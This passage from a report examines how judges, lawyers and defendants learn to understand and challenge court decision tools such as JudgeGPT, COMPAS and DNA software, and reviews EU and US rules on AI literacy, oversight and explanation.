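### No test of whether judges caught errors

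The paper does not report what the judges learned, which is its most important gap on the question of literacy. The judges took quizzes and handed in assignments, and more than 95% submitted at least one, but the paper gives no comprehension scores. The researchers also did not test whether judges could recognise a false citation or a misread statute. The platform records they describe include logins and conversations, but not whether a judge opened a footnote to check a source.

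The researchers report only indirect measures of quality. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1% of the average rate, and the decline was borderline statistically significant. These were appeals within the district courts, and the researchers did not yet have data on how often higher courts reversed decisions. Appeal rates also would not capture errors that went unchallenged because a litigant could not afford an appeal or did not notice that the decision misstated a case it cited.

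The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted during the courses. A language model compared pairs of opinions written by the same judge before and after the course, with no indication of which came first. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of pairs for judges with the tool and the targeted course, against 42% for judges without access, but the difference was not clearly significant. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 pairs, and the model's choices matched theirs 71% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%).

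The raters scored opinions on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. A well-written opinion could score highly even if one of its precedents did not support it, unless a rater knew the case or looked it up. According to an appendix, access without targeted training may lower the quality of opinions. The paper's estimate for the group with access but no such training is positive, but too imprecise to show whether quality rose or fell.

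The lecturers could easily have added a direct test to the last session by giving all three groups the same ten JudgeGPT answers, some accurate and some with planted errors, and counting how many of each kind the judges accepted. Repeating the test a year later would have shown whether the habit of checking lasted.

The only long-term figures are for how many people used JudgeGPT. In March 2025, 692 people logged in at least once. In May 2026, only 234 of the 1,531 people with accounts did. The counts combine both courses and include a few test accounts and court staff. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots, since, as The Decoder points out, the GPT-4 models in JudgeGPT are older than today's reasoning models. Any who did would have to apply what they learned to a tool that may not link its claims to Pakistani cases.

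### Econometrics for new officials

An earlier trial in Pakistan did test what people had learned. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*) taught about 200 officials entering a government training academy. They were new recruits, though the paper calls them deputy ministers, and were selected by an examination that about 15,000 people take each year.

Half of the officials studied *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke on how to tell causes from coincidences, first with randomised trials and then without them. The others studied *Mindsight*, a self-help book. Each group watched lectures by an author of its book, wrote two graded essays and discussed how to apply the ideas at work. The *Mastering 'Metrics* course taught methods of evaluation and some of the mathematics behind them.

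To separate the effect of the course from the officials' interest in it, the researchers let each official choose a high or low chance of receiving the textbook, then held a lottery. An official who chose a high chance could still receive the self-help book, so the researchers could compare equally keen officials who received different books.

Four to six months later, the officials who had studied econometrics scored between 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular assessments of research methods and public policy. That would move an average official to between the 69th and 79th percentile. The researchers had not asked for these assessments, so the officials had no reason to give answers that would please them. This is some of the best evidence that busy professionals can learn to think about research methods and remember the material months later.

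The researchers also tested how officials used evidence. Each official chose between two policies, deworming schoolchildren or building computer labs in schools. They then read a summary of a randomised trial of deworming, which had found a 13% improvement in long-run labor market outcomes, and chose again. Among those who had studied econometrics, support for deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Only people who had expected an effect smaller than 13% changed their choice, which is consistent with their responding to the trial's result. The officials who had read the self-help book did not shift towards deworming, and some moved their beliefs away from the evidence.

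The test could not show whether the course made the officials better judges of evidence, because it included only one kind of evidence. A person who had merely learned the rule "believe randomised trials" would have made the same choices as one who could assess a trial's quality. The officials never saw a badly conducted trial or a careful study of another kind. Researchers have also argued for years about how large the long-term benefits of deworming are, so switching to deworming was not clearly the right answer.

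After the course, the officials were prepared to spend 300% more public money on randomised trials and 50% less on correlational data. Their interest in advice from senior officials did not change. They had clearly learned that correlation does not establish causation, but they had also adopted a school of thought about which evidence is worth having. Correlational data can still be what an official needs, for instance to find out how well a score predicts missed hearings.

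*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), a registry entry, describes a second experiment designed to separate these possibilities better. The plan was to assign 300 tax officers to a course in econometrics or another course. Half of the officers would then read a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax payments, and the other half would read a correlational study with the same message. If the econometrics course teaches officers to tell strong evidence from weak, its graduates should send more reminders after reading the trial but not after reading the correlational study. The researchers planned to measure how many reminders officers sent and how much tax they collected. The registry entry contains no results.

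A similar experiment with judges could use two validation studies of the same risk score, one sound and one based on the wrong population. Kovera and McAuliff also varied the quality of a study, but did not teach the judges first.

### Economics courses and antitrust appeals

Exams and hypothetical choices don't show whether technical training changes real rulings. The closest evidence comes from short economics courses that American judges have taken since the 1970s.

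In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), the economist Michael Baye and the law professor Joshua Wright examined antitrust decisions by federal courts and administrative judges from 1996 to 2006. Parties were more likely to appeal when the case involved complex economic evidence. They were less likely to appeal when the judge had taken basic economics training, but only in the simpler cases.

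If the training caused the difference, this is roughly what one would expect from a short course. A judge who has learned what a market share means can handle a routine dispute better but will still struggle when two experts disagree about how to design a regression.

Judges chose whether to attend these courses. Baye and Wright controlled statistically for differences between cases and judges, but they could control only for differences that had been measured. But if the judges who signed up were simply more able, one might expect fewer appeals against their complex decisions too.

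Appeals are also an imperfect measure of competence. A losing party appeals if it expects to do better in a higher court. Many appeals judges had attended the same kind of course, so a trial judge who reasoned in the same economic terms might have been harder to overturn even if the decision was wrong.

### Did economics training change skills or values?

The best-known of these courses was the Manne programme, a two-week introduction to economics named after the law professor Henry Manne. Almost half of all federal judges attended it between 1976 and 1999. Elliott Ash, who later taught the JudgeGPT course, studied its effects with Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2026). They analysed the published opinions of the federal appeals courts and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts.

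They dealt with judges' choosing to attend by following the same judges over time. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect = (change among judges who attended) − (change among other judges over the same period)

If judges who attended the course ruled for government agencies in 60% of cases before it and 50% afterwards, while other judges went from 60% to 57%, the estimated effect would be −10 − (−3), or −7 percentage points. If judges who like economics have always ruled against agencies more often, this does not distort the estimate, because it was also true before the course. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so the judges who attended did not simply receive different cases. The estimate would be wrong if judges tended to sign up when their views were already changing.

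After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also reached more conservative decisions in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favored weaker antitrust enforcement. District judges who had attended imposed longer criminal sentences. Mehmood and colleagues, whose team also includes Chen, cite an earlier version of the study as attributing up to 30% of the American judiciary's recent shift towards economic conservatism to economics training.

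The economic language is a sign that judges had learned something and used it, in some cases for years. It is harder to say whether their decisions improved. A judge who has learned how a regulation can raise prices may now notice a real cost that she used to overlook. She may also have come to care more about efficiency and less about other aims of the law. Either change would make her rule against agencies more often, so counting rulings cannot distinguish them. Longer prison sentences are similarly hard to interpret. They could follow from the theory that harsher punishment deters crime, but a two-week course does not teach a judge how strong the deterrent effect is for the defendant in front of her.

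Baye and Wright's results look like a gain in competence, and Ash and colleagues' look more like a change in values, but the same kind of course could produce both. For example, a judge who becomes more skeptical of antitrust claims may also explain her decisions in a way that gives the parties fewer grounds for appeal.

A course on AI can also change attitudes. In the JudgeGPT trial, judges rated their support for using generative AI in their work on a scale from 1 to 4. Judges without access averaged 3.5. Both groups with access averaged about 0.2 points higher, whichever course they had taken, so using the tool probably raised support. But judges who had taken the targeted course were more likely than judges without access to say that an AI course could make them more productive. The increase in the general-course group was smaller and not statistically significant.

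The people who built JudgeGPT also taught the course and evaluated the results. They declare no competing financial interests, and they warned judges about the tool's faults. A company that sells a risk score and trains judges to use it would have a stronger reason to play down the score's errors. As courts start to require training, they could test whether judges accept more wrong scores after such a course than before it.

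## What happens when defendants and their lawyers challenge a tool

A defendant who disputes a score has a harder task than a judge in a training course, who has to learn only enough to use the tool sensibly. The defendant has to show that the score is wrong and then persuade somebody with the power to correct it. Court records and interviews with defense lawyers give some idea of how much technical understanding helps.

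### What Eric Loomis could see

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, with three bar charts showing a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

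The same report warned that risk scores are not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as sentencing factors anyway. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check a score's accuracy when Northpointe kept the score's weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley. She pointed out that Loomis could see the scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could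 correct any wrong answer, or offer other evidence that the scores overstated his risk.

He could not see how the program weighted the answers. He also could not be sure it used only those 21 answers, since COMPAS draws on up to 137 variables, according to *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. If he had found that the true number of arrests was 11, he could not have told whether the correction would change his score, whereas Owen's lawyer can answer that kind of question about the PSA in a minute.

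The defense hired an expert, David Thompson, who testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration, a criticism that required only use knowledge. He also said that the court did not know whether the program compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Thompson's training let him see that this information was missing, but he could not supply it.

The two sides even disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers said it only compared men with other men. A man would score higher than a woman with identical answers if Loomis was right, but probably lower if the state was right, because a high total is less unusual among men, who reoffend more often on average. Bradley concluded that using gender makes the scores more accurate, without deciding which side was right.

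Full access might not have helped Loomis much. Horne said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged he would not be challenging the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. Loomis also claimed that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but the court did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. The legal blog Written Description (2017) reported that the United States Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views and then declined to hear the case.

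### A warning in place of an explanation

Bradley allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the determining factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge has to give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and should give five cautions:

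- The company has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
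- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. They reasonably summarize knowledge about the tool's use and evaluation, but they apply equally to every defendant. A judge with two defendants who both score 8 out of 10 will read the same five points about each and has no way to tell which score to discount. Even with the point about race, the judge can't tell how large an adjustment would be fair. A local table of how many people with each score reoffended would be more useful, but Wisconsin did not have one.

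*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021), tested the court's warnings on 878 members of the American public with jury experience. Participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

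The participants were not judges, and they made bail decisions rather than sentencing decisions. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment on secondary-school pupils and ChatGPT, in which a general warning did not help either.

Horne had not seen the five cautions when he sentenced Loomis. Bradley still upheld the sentence, because Horne had given the score little or no weight. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. An appeals court would struggle to enforce this distinction, since the main evidence of how much a score mattered is the judge's own account.

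Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion but wrote separately that "this court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At oral argument, the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy. The court refused without explanation, although the majority opinion cites the company's publications. Abrahamson thought the justices could have read the brief and allowed for the company's financial interest. However, the brief might not have revealed the tool's weights.

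Besides not having access to the secret formula, the court lacked the expertise to assess publicly available research on COMPAS. Bradley described two studies done for California's prison department. The 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while the 2010 study found it reliable overall but found that its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. In a footnote, she wrote that the court was not in a position to evaluate the reliability of such research. This is very close to the situation Brewer worried about, in which judges have to deal with conflicting science that they cannot assess.

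Abrahamson wanted trial judges to explain a tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This is more demanding than reading a warning. A judge who cannot evaluate the tool might copy the explanation from an earlier case, but a defense lawyer could at least point out its errors.

In 2022, Jose Rodriguez challenged a parole denial before the highest court in Massachusetts. The denial was based partly on a different risk instrument, the LS/CMI. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed a brief calling the tool unfair and opaque, and reported that Justice Wendlandt questioned the parole board's lawyer about issues from the brief (EPIC, 2022). Rodriguez benefited from technical work he did not have to do himself, although the questioning does not show that the brief affected the decision.

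### The answer to question 19

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, did most of the technical work on his own score. At 16, he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. When the parole board turned him down in July 2016, he had served about 26 years, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. One of the board's main concerns was his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

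*Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article by the defense lawyer Rebecca Wexler, describes how Rodríguez investigated his score. New York's version of COMPAS included a prisoner's official disciplinary record, but question 19 also asked the evaluator whether the prisoner appeared "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had answered yes.

The company would not disclose how much the answer to question 19 counted, so Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on every other question. When another man was reassessed, only his answer to question 19 changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Rodríguez had in effect built a counterfactual explanation without access to the formula.

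Rodríguez's evidence was strong, but another prisoner's result could not prove what would happen to his own score. The effect of an input can depend on the rest of the record, even in a simple points system. Removing a pending charge worth 3 points would lower Owen's new-arrest score from 5 to 3, but a defendant with 13 points would still score 6 without those 3 points. Rodríguez needed someone to rerun the program on his own form with one answer changed, which would not have required the company to reveal any weights.

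He persuaded the staff member responsible for his assessment, who wrote to him that September that the answer "should be changed" before his next hearing. Nobody reassessed him, even though he wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score, and this time the board released him.

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a shorter article by Wexler published in the New York Times the same month, says that Rodríguez could not explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it. The longer account shows more clearly what stopped him. He knew which answer was wrong, so ignorance of the tool was not the main problem. Secrecy prevented him from proving exactly how much the answer mattered, and even when a member of staff agreed with him, he had no way to make the prison act. A course might have saved him some of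 the detective work, but it would not have removed either obstacle.

It is also unclear how much the score contributed to the first refusal, since a later panel released him despite it. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* points out that New York law lists the factors parole commissioners must consider but does not specify how to weight them. The institute reviewed 168 hearing transcripts in 2023 and found that most people refused parole had low COMPAS scores, according to San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*. The scores may still have influenced decisions, because an even larger share of the people the board released may have had low scores. But a prisoner who gets his score corrected may face a decision that nobody can fully explain.

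The secrecy continued after his case. Fordham Law News (2023) reported that the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the lack of transparency around the version of COMPAS that New York's parole board used.

Some prisoners could understand their scores completely and find no errors to correct. ProPublica reported that TIGER, a risk tool used for parole in Louisiana, relies on facts a prisoner cannot change and ignores his efforts at rehabilitation. Before his hearing, Calvin Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, but none of that could improve his score. Someone in his position has to challenge the law or the choice of inputs, because the arithmetic may be correct.

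### Who examines the source code

Disputes about DNA software require more specialised knowledge. When a sample contains small amounts of DNA from several people, laboratories use programs that compare two explanations of it:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the DNA evidence. H₁ might be that it came from the defendant and two unknown people, and H₂ that it came from three unknown people. The result, called a likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂.

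The choice of hypotheses can greatly change the result. Suppose the evidence is a million times more probable under H₁ than under an H₂ in which three unknown people left the DNA. If the defense thinks the defendant's brother was there instead, H₂ should be that the DNA came from the brother and two unknown people. Brothers share much of their DNA, so the ratio might fall to a hundred. The program could have calculated both figures correctly. A defense lawyer can learn in an afternoon to ask which hypotheses the laboratory compared.

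To check whether the program calculates correctly, someone has to read its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Defendants have often had trouble getting that code. The table shows the outcomes of four disputes that Wexler describes in the Washington Monthly and The New York Times.

| Case | Decision on access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Chubbs*, California, 2015 | An appeals court let the developer of the program TrueAllele keep its code secret | Prosecutors and courts across the country cited the ruling |
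| Billy Ray Johnson, California | The court refused access to TrueAllele's code, although his lawyer offered to keep it confidential | He received life without parole |
| Michael Robinson, Pennsylvania, 2016 | The judge refused access to TrueAllele's code | He was acquitted in 2017 |
| A defendant in New York, 2016 | A federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code of its own program | Defense experts found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors |

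In the New York case, expert witnesses found the function soon after they received the code. Neither the defendant nor his lawyer could have discovered it by learning how likelihood ratios work. The experts needed a court order to get the code, and the city had successfully resisted disclosing it for years.

Robinson's judge refused to order the developer to disclose the code because she thought he might then decline to testify, which would seriously handicap the prosecution. The developers of STRmix, the main competitor, have a policy of showing its code to defendants under a court order that protects its confidentiality. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases.

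Some defendants manage without experts, but few have the persistence or time it takes. Daniel Rigmaiden, arrested for fraud in 2008, was convinced that police had located him with a secret device. He represented himself from his cell for years, and eventually noticed the word "Stingray" in a handwritten note in his 14,000-page file. A Stingray is a machine that imitates a mobile phone tower. Some courts have since ruled that police need a warrant to use one.

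### What public defenders are missing

For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi interviewed 13 public defenders and four technical or legal specialists who work with them. The interviews, held between December 2022 and August 2023, covered software that produces evidence or leads, mostly DNA programs and facial recognition, but not risk scores.

Training could have helped with one of the problems they describe. When DNA programs were new, some lawyers did not realise that software had produced the result in a laboratory report. The report did not always name the program, and these lawyers did not know that a likelihood ratio was a sign that one had been used. A lawyer who knows this can at least start asking questions.

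A challenge depends on getting information about the tool in time and being free to share it with the court, which a course cannot ensure. One participant asked a company for its records of software bugs and learned that there were none. Another said that police had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. One company asked experts to sign an agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped them from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. Sometimes the information arrived just before trial, or the client waited in jail for it.

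Defenders could ask the laboratory to run a DNA program again with different hypotheses. Several were reluctant to ask because, they said, laboratories would tell the prosecutor and reveal the defense's strategy.

Defendants often had no legal way to challenge facial recognition. Police use the software to pick a suspect, then show a witness his photograph along with five others. If the witness chooses him, prosecutors present the identification at trial and describe the software's match as only an investigative lead. Admissibility hearings cover only evidence that a party wants to use at trial, so the defense cannot use them to contest the software search. One defender asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative software, and most refused.

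Public defenders are also short of time and money. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. In New Orleans, individual defenders once handled as many as 19,000 minor cases a year, leaving seven minutes per client. At that rate, a 20-hour course would take as much time as about 170 clients. Independent experts are scarce because many people with the right knowledge work for the government or for software companies. In one participant's area, the court also didn't pay experts until the end of a case.

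The participants thought that judges and jurors trusted the software too readily, especially when it involved DNA. The researchers did not interview judges or prosecutors, so this is only one side's view. Their view also contrasts with Pruss's interviews in Pennsylvania, where judges paid little attention to a risk instrument. Judges may well be more skeptical of a statistical forecast than of DNA analysis, which has a reputation for convicting the right person.

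The defenders were most positive about having someone in the office who understood the technology. One said that having in-house experts made a "night and day" difference. Another described analysts who did not know how courts use evidence and lawyers who could not follow the analysts. This defender recommended a technically minded lawyer as a go-between. An overstretched office might therefore gain more from training one such lawyer thoroughly than from giving everyone a short course. The interviews did not measure whether either kind of training leads to better challenges. An office could test this by giving trained and untrained lawyers the same laboratory reports and counting how many recognise the software and request the right records.

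Defendants are largely missing from this evidence. Jin and Salehi did not interview any, and they caution against treating public defenders' views as a substitute. Court records do not measure how well defendants understand the tools. Researchers could test this directly by showing people awaiting a hearing their own risk report with one entry altered, then asking them to find the mistake and say whether correcting it would change the score.

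### The challenges that leave no ruling

Several participants told Jin and Salehi that when they came close to a serious challenge, the prosecutor or the company withdrew the software evidence, or the prosecutor offered a better plea deal. Lawyers have a duty to do what is best for their client, so they usually accepted. But then no judge ruled on the software, and the defense learned nothing that could help the next client.

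This makes published decisions a poor guide to how often challenges succeed. Suppose lawyers bring 100 serious challenges. In 60 of them, the prosecutor withdraws the evidence or offers a better deal. Judges rule on the other 40 and side with the defense in four. Someone who read only the rulings would see a success rate of 10%, although 64 of the 100 defendants gained something.

The evidence also leaves out cases in which the defendant's lawyer never learned that police used software, and so could not object to it. Jin and Salehi found their participants through a national mailing list and their own contacts, so they probably spoke to lawyers who knew more about software than most. Rodríguez's story became public because one of his letters reached a lawyer who was writing about trade secrets. Loomis could appeal because the judge mentioned the score in open court when he ruled out probation.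 A defendant may have nothing to appeal if a score influences the judge but the judge does not mention it.

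## What the law asks users to know, and remedies that ask less of them

Few laws specify what a judge must know before using a decision tool. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most. It places duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them, including courts. It also gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them.

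### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

Article 4 of the Act applies to all AI systems, from risk scores to chatbots. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Organisations now only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom. They do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

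The lawmakers justified the change mainly by citing the burden on smaller businesses. This is a weak reason to relax the duty for courts, but the new wording covers them too. A court that offers its judges an optional webinar could probably comply even if they learn nothing from it.

The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur confirms in *AI literacy* that organisations need no set curriculum, certificate or AI officer. It suggests teaching the basics of data and AI first, then the technical aspects of the system in use, then whatever each role requires. "Technical aspects" could mean anything from a diagram to a regression equation. The regulator also advises organisations to keep records and check whether the training met its objectives, because they could be in breach of their duty of care if a lack of AI literacy leads to harm.

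Defendants gain little from Article 4. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes the knowledge of affected persons, but the duty covers only an organisation's staff and others who operate a system on its behalf, so it doesn't require anyone to teach defendants.

### Stronger duties for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. Gültekin-Várkonyi considers predictive tools in criminal courts a clear example, but she points out that some rule-based tools may not meet the legal definition of AI, even though they can affect people just as much. A European court that uses a points table like the PSA, which is the easiest kind of tool to teach, might therefore not have to follow these rules.

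Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists what the overseer must be able to do and the kind of knowledge each task seems to need if a European court used a tool like the PSA.

| Task under Article 14 | Knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | Evaluation | Knowing that a score can predict well in one county and badly in another |
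| Detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Use and evaluation | Noticing that the report still counts a dropped charge |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Use | Reading the file before accepting the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Evaluation | Knowing how many local people with a score of 4 came to court |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Use | Knowing that the recommendation is not binding |

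None of these tasks requires mathematical knowledge, although it would help users find errors in a points table. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest requirement, because aircrews who had learned about this bias made as many mistakes as those who had not. A judge could meet the requirement and still follow bad advice.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This duty is more realistic than a literacy requirement alone, because a judge who understands a tool may still lack the time to check it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the duty stayed in place when Article 4 was softened. But Article 26 does not define competence or require anyone to test it.

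Nobody knows yet how well these articles work. They apply to AI systems used in courts from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than lawmakers first planned. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a system's design changes significantly before then.

### Is a formula an explanation?

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice considered how much mathematics a person can be expected to follow. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had reached that rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

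The judges held that this right requires a company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, which personal data it used and how it used them to reach the result, even if the calculation is complex. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet that requirement.

The ruling requires the company to explain its decision in terms the customer can understand. If the company sent only the two-line formula for a logistic regression with twenty weights, the disclosure would be complete and a statistician could recompute the score, but most customers would learn nothing. The required explanation replaces some of the mathematical teaching that customers would otherwise need. A statistician might still prefer the formula, because a short explanation can leave out the one weight that is wrong.

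The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is a counterfactual explanation, which all eight American judges in Yacoby and colleagues' interviews misread at first. A customer who asks why the company refused a contract may find it easier to understand than those judges did, because it concerns only the customer's own data. But the Court did not rely on any experiment, so a company that chooses this form should test whether its customers understand it.

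The ruling also requires a company that considers its method a trade secret to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure altogether. Under such a rule, Equivant could not keep the weights of COMPAS entirely secret, but someone at the authority or the court would need the skill to examine them.

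A defendant cannot rely directly on the ruling. The GDPR does not cover criminal prosecutions, which have their own directive, and the right concerns automated decisions. The Court held in an earlier case that a company's score can count as such a decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily, but a judge who treats a score as one factor among several probably does not rely on it heavily enough.

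Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a human is involved (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The affected person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

This is less than an explanation of how the model works. A judge could tell Owen that the system gave him 4 out of 6 for failure to appear, that she treated this as a minor factor, and that his pending charge mattered more. She would need use knowledge to say this, and he would need hardly any technical knowledge to understand it. Her answer would not tell him whether the 4 was correct. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86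 must allow people to challenge a decision effectively, which would require more detail. The research project AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where no other EU law provides such a right.

The Omnibus left the start date of Article 86 at August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so few people are likely to be able to use the right before then.

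### What court policies and courses teach

The senior judiciary of England and Wales set out its approach to AI on 9 October 2026 in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The statement describes the approach as "cautious but positive" and allows AI to support judicial decisions but not replace them. It guides the senior judges and officials who plan training, pilots and governance. Its main safeguard, quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), is that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

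This is mostly a demand for use knowledge, together with the ordinary expertise of a judge. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and explained at the time that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. But a judge who asks for a summary of documents she has not read can verify it fully only by reading them, which removes much of the benefit. The problem is a practical one, since document summaries and transcription are among the current pilots listed in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026).

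The statement complements separate guidance for individual judges, last updated in October 2025. That guidance advises judges to learn a tool's basic capabilities and limitations before using it, and discourages using chatbots for legal research they cannot verify.

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit organisation that supports American state courts, offers them a set of courses called *Building AI literacy with role-based learning*. It has more than 20 videos, webinars and guidance documents for six roles: judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters. Eight of the resources are for everyone. The listed topics include fairness, human oversight, legal research, translation, deepfakes and invented answers, but not error rates, base rates or validation studies, which a judge needs to assess a risk score. The courses are for people who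 work for courts, so the six roles do not include public defenders.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published international *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in 2025. Their 15 principles include human oversight and the ability to audit a system. Under the guidelines, judges should understand what a tool is for and where it fails, but they don't need to know the mathematics. A 2023 UNESCO toolkit provides teaching modules on AI in the justice system and the legal and human rights questions it raises.

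Partnership on AI's proposal *Requirement 6*, written for American risk assessment instruments, comes closest to calling for evaluation knowledge. The nonprofit wants judges and lawyers to be trained regularly on what a score means, a tool's error rates and limitations, and how to challenge a classification. It says the training should probably include confidence intervals, the ranges within which true rates are likely to fall. It also acknowledges that researchers need to find out which forms of training help.

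None of these programmes appears to have published a measurement of what judges learned. The NCSC describes its resources and intended audience but does not report test scores or whether trained staff catch more errors. Counts of courses and participants would satisfy the EU's new Article 4, but a defendant could not learn from them whether his judge can read a validation study.

### A stalled rule on machine-generated evidence

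Federal courts in the United States have considered a rule that would require judges to use what they know about evaluating AI tools. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires judges to check the reliability of an expert's conclusion, but a party may be able to avoid this check by offering a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the output would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

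The rule has not taken effect and may never do so. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that the proposal drew more than 70 written comments. On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance it, and in June the Standing Committee, which supervises rule changes, sent it back for revision and more study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panelists at a meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Soon afterwards, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

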